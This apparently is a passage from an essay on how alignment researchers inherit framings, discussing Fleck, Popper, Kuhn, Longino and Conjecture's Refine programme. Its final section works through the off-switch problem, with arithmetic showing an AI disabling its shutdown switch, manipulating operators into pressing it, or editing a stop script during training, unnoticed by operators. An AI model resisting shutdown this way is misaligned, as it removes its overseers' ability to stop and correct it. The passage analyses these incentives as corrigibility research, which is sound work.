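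Belonging to several thought collectives does weaken Fleck's claim about awareness, but mainly for people in an unusual position. Fleck seems to have wanted more such people. Gautero, in *Collectifs de pensée et savoirs situés*, quotes his 1936 statement that the theory of knowledge "must become a comparative science" that covers many thought styles.

### Popper's prisoners

Popper thought escape was much easier. In the volume that contains Masterman's index of paradigms, he admitted that everyone is caught in a framework of theories, expectations, past experience and language. But he called them prisoners only in a "Pickwickian" sense, meaning not really, because "if we try, we can break out of our framework at any time". He said they would then be in another framework, but a "better and roomier" one that they could also leave.

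His example of a roomier framework was Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists can use it to show that Newton's theory is an excellent approximation in most cases and to work out where the approximation fails. They can therefore compare the two theories and explain why Newton's worked so well.

Popper rejected the view that people cannot have a rational and fruitful discussion unless they share basic assumptions or agree on some for the purpose. He called this the myth of the framework, the title of his 1976 essay, and Patton quotes his definition in *From Popper to Standpoint Theory*. Popper thought the myth "exaggerates a difficulty into an impossibility". He accepted that discussion is hard between people who grew up with different frameworks, but said that nothing is more fruitful. He also thought the myth was dangerous, because people who believe they cannot argue with each other may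 fight instead.

Kuhn answered that if people could routinely step into someone else's framework, his critics should have had no special difficulty stepping into his. He thought their attempts suggested that they did find it difficult.

A follower of Kuhn can also say that Popper attacked a view Kuhn did not need to hold. Patton points out, as Kuhn did in his reply to Davidson, that people can understand a claim they cannot translate into their own terms. Her example is a 1920s dispute between the mathematicians L. E. J. Brouwer and David Hilbert. Brouwer did not accept that a mathematical object exists just because assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction, so he rejected proofs that Hilbert accepted. They reasoned by different rules, but each could give reasons for his own rules.

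One of Popper's own examples counts against his claim that people can break out of a framework "at any time". He complained that Marxists blamed criticism on class prejudice, Freudians on repression, and followers of Alfred Adler on the critic's need to feel superior. If a framework gives its members a reason to dismiss every critic, they will seldom try to leave it.

Popper and the later Kuhn therefore agree that people can learn a second framework, which is enough to reject the strong claim. They disagree about how often people do this and how hard it is, and Popper offered no evidence on either point.

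### Judging a framing by standards learned with it

Popper's word "better" raises a further difficulty, known as the regress problem. Suppose a student wants to know whether her supervisor's approach is good. She needs a standard, such as whether the approach produces exact definitions, but she learned from the same supervisor that exact definitions matter. If she looks for a second standard to judge the first, she can ask where she learned that one too. She can go on like this without end, argue in a circle, or stop at a standard she has not examined. Fleck accepted something close to this, since he thought that anyone who accepts a style's standards of justification has already accepted the style.

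The argument shows that researchers can't examine all their assumptions at once. It doesn't rule out examining any single assumption while relying on the others. The serologists, for example, trusted their controls and learned from them that their test did not depend on syphilitic antigen. Students also bring standards they learned long before their research training, such as arithmetic and the rule that a theory should not contradict itself.

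The regress is a bigger problem when the assumption in doubt is about what counts as an answer. At ARC, for example, one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a training method. A member who wonders whether this rule is too strict cannot find out by looking for more counterexamples.

### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino moved the task from the individual to the community, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argued that scientists always need background assumptions to connect evidence with a hypothesis. A scientist may be unable to see her own, but a colleague who does not share them can point them out. Longino therefore treated objectivity as something that communities have, to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how well they meet four conditions for effective criticism:

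- They have recognised places for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- They respond to criticism, so that their beliefs change over time as a result.
- They have public standards to which critics can appeal.
- They treat qualified members as intellectual equals, and nobody's view prevails merely because of that person's power. Longino later called this "tempered" equality, since it allows for differences in expertise.

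In principle, alignment theorists meet the first condition fairly well, because they publish on forums where critics can reply the same day. But in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), the organiser of a training programme complained that even established researchers got little feedback on the Alignment Forum and newcomers almost none. Newcomers relied mainly on other researchers for criticism, but most did not know any. Mentoring programmes have grown since then, but a mentor who criticises a newcomer's work usually shares her framing.

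Their record on the second condition is mixed. MIRI's researchers changed their approach after running into problems with Löb's theorem, but the dispute about language models and human values ended with both sides claiming that the old essays supported them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which criticisms a mentor circle has acted on, because members seldom announce that they have dropped an assumption.

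Public standards are even scarcer. Everyone accepts that a proof should be valid, but members of one circle may want exact definitions while members of another want methods that survive counterexamples. A critic who appeals to one standard may therefore not persuade people who hold the other. Members of a single circle agree more, but they acquired their standards along with the framing.

A mentor circle by itself does worst on equality. A fellow on a ten-week placement depends on her mentor for advice, introductions and perhaps a recommendation. She can disagree about a step in a proof at little risk. Telling the mentor that his research question is poor is more awkward, and she has probably had less time than he has to think about it. Programmes could reduce this dependence by giving fellows a second mentor from a different circle.

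A group of five people does not have to meet all four conditions itself if it belongs to a larger community that does. But that community also has to include someone who does not share the assumption in question. If every alignment theorist learned from the same essays, they could criticise one another freely and fairly for years and still miss the assumptions in those essays. This is why Longino wanted scientific communities to include varied points of view. Patton thinks Popper neglected the same problem by praising criticism without asking who has to be in the community for people to recognise a good objection.

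### Methods for a single researcher

A researcher can also try to identify her framing on her own. No controlled test shows that any of the following methods leads researchers to better questions, so the case for each rests on examples and on evidence from other tasks.

A researcher can write out her disciplinary matrix by listing the formulas, models, values and exemplars she relies on, starting with the exemplars because they are the easiest to name. She might choose five problems that she would give a new student and ask what all five take as given. People can dispute an assumption once somebody writes it down, as Newton's first law shows. But she can list only what she notices, and Polanyi and Kuhn both thought that researchers cannot fully state what guides them. She will probably learn more by exchanging lists with someone from another group and looking for entries that appear on only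 one list.

Turner's complaints about "reward" and similar words suggest replacing a loaded term with a description of the mechanism. A researcher rewrites an argument without the term and checks whether each step still follows. If a step no longer follows, the term was supplying a premise. This method works best when the researcher knows the mechanism, which nobody does for "agency".

A researcher can walk her argument through one concrete case by picking a particular system and saying what it does at each step. A general claim often holds only if everything else stays equal, and in a concrete case a listener can point to something that changes. In the chess experiment, players found the shorter checkmate once the familiar one no longer worked. By analogy, she could choose a case in which her usual answer is unavailable.

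A newcomer can learn another group's vocabulary from the inside by working through its exercises before she reads any criticism of them. According to Patton, she should then be able to state her own claim and theirs, explain why the two seem to conflict, and work out whether they really do. A stricter test would be to predict how members of the other group will judge a new problem and then ask them. Kuhn's reading of Aristotle and Brewster's eventual understanding of Herschel show that people can learn another vocabulary from the inside. But this is the slowest of these methods, and a newcomer on a three-month stipend may not have the time.

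### Refine, an attempt to train newcomers differently

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company in London, tried to prevent new alignment researchers from absorbing established framings. Adam Shimi, who led its research on how alignment researchers produce knowledge, set up a programme called Refine. He thought existing programmes relied too heavily on established theorists as mentors, so newcomers absorbed what he called "ontological commitments", which are close to framings, and then found it hard to explore very different ideas. He described the programme now called MATS as an "accelerated PhD model" that trained people for existing agendas.

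Refine was meant to produce theorists with their own new research agendas. Five participants received a stipend from August to October. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers argue, then ten weeks proposing, discussing and writing up ideas. Shimi was a generalist mentor who would look for the assumptions and weaknesses in each idea without steering participants towards his own research agenda. Five established researchers agreed to judge some of the results.

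Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports how the five participants stood a few weeks after the programme ended.

| Outcome | Participants |
|---|---|
| Pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different from established approaches | 2 |
| Still developing a research idea | 1 |
| Found a neglected way to help the field grow | 1 |
| Felt they needed more skills before working on alignment | 1 |

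Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 against its stated aim. He was happier with other results. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though other researchers were less favourable. Some participants had also worked in the field before.

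Shimi blamed the failure partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, where many alignment researchers came from, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more carefully for people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate working alone, and that the sessions had spent too much time on his concepts and too little on exercises such as finding holes in models of alignment.

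He also came to doubt the aim. He wrote that training people to invent new agendas leaves the next generation with the hard question of what would solve alignment. Conjecture did not plan a second cohort.

Refine is weak evidence on whether mentors narrow their students' questions. It had five participants and no comparison group, and very few researchers produce a radically new agenda within three months. The participants were also exposed to existing framings. Before it began, they read posts by five established researchers, including Christiano and Wentworth, and two of them already knew the field well. The outside judges were established researchers too, so an unfamiliar idea would have had to impress people who had learned their standards elsewhere in the field. If anything, the result suggests that removing the specialist mentor is not enough to produce radically new agendas when newcomers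 come from the same communities and read the same posts.

### The off switch, from start to finish

Suppose a newcomer joins a circle that works on agent foundations and takes up the question of how a designer should write an AI's goal so that the AI lets its operators switch it off.

She starts with a simple case. The AI gains 10 points for finishing a task and none if the operators switch it off first, which it expects with probability 0.2. It can disable the switch at a cost of 0.5 points. Its options are worth:

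- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Disable the switch: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

The AI disables the switch. She therefore adds a reward of *c* points for being switched off, which makes leaving the switch alone worth 8 + 0.2*c*. This is at least 9.5 if *c* is 7.5 or more. But the AI might also trick the operators into pressing the switch, again losing 0.5 points, and end up with *c* − 0.5. To prevent this, *c* must be no more than about 10.6. A reward of 10, equal to the value of finishing, meets both conditions. Alignment theorists have studied this idea under the name utility indifference. She could spend years on its complications, such as an AI that builds a second machine with no switch.

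Before doing so, she writes out her disciplinary matrix. Her formula is expected value. Her model is an AI that compares every plan by a single goal, and she values results that hold however capable the AI is. Her exemplars are Newcomb's problem and the diamond maximizer. In both, somebody has supplied a goal or is about to write one, and she assumes the same in her own question.

Next she looks for a loaded term and finds one in the sentence "the AI wants to avoid being switched off". In her model, the sentence means that a program calculates 8 for one plan and 9.5 for another and carries out the second. In a large trained network, she can't point to such a calculation or to a place where a designer could enter *c*. She can say only that training made some actions more likely than others.

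So she considers a system working on a long programming job. A script ends the job when an operator sends a signal, and the system can edit that script. In training, operators stop one in five of the runs in which the script is intact. A finished run scores 10, a stopped run scores 0, and a run in which the system edits the script scores 9.5 because editing takes time. The average score is 8 with the script intact and 9.5 with it edited, so the simple training algorithm described earlier makes editing more likely.

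She considers discarding the stopped runs so they can't influence the system. That would change nothing in this algorithm, because a score of 0 already leaves the parameter unchanged. If she scores stopped runs at 10 instead, the averages become 10 and 9.5, and training favours leaving the script alone.

The arithmetic is the same as before, but *c* is now a score that trainers give during training instead of part of the AI's goal. Her original solution survives as one case within a wider framing, much as Newton's theory does within Einstein's. The wider framing also raises a new question about whether a system that has learned to leave one script alone will accept a kind of stop that never occurred in training, such as an operator withdrawing its access to the computer. A laboratory could test this by training a system with one kind of stop and then trying another.

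She then takes both versions to other people. A colleague in agent foundations may reply that a capable enough system will compare plans it has never tried, so her first calculation describes it well. Someone who trained at ARC might ask how operators who relied on the system's own reports would know it had edited the script. Neither disputes her arithmetic. She and the first colleague disagree about whether trained systems search for new ways to avoid a stop, and the laboratory test would give some evidence about that, at least for current systems. If systems trained to accept one kind of stop regularly find ways around the others, she has a good reason to return to her original question.
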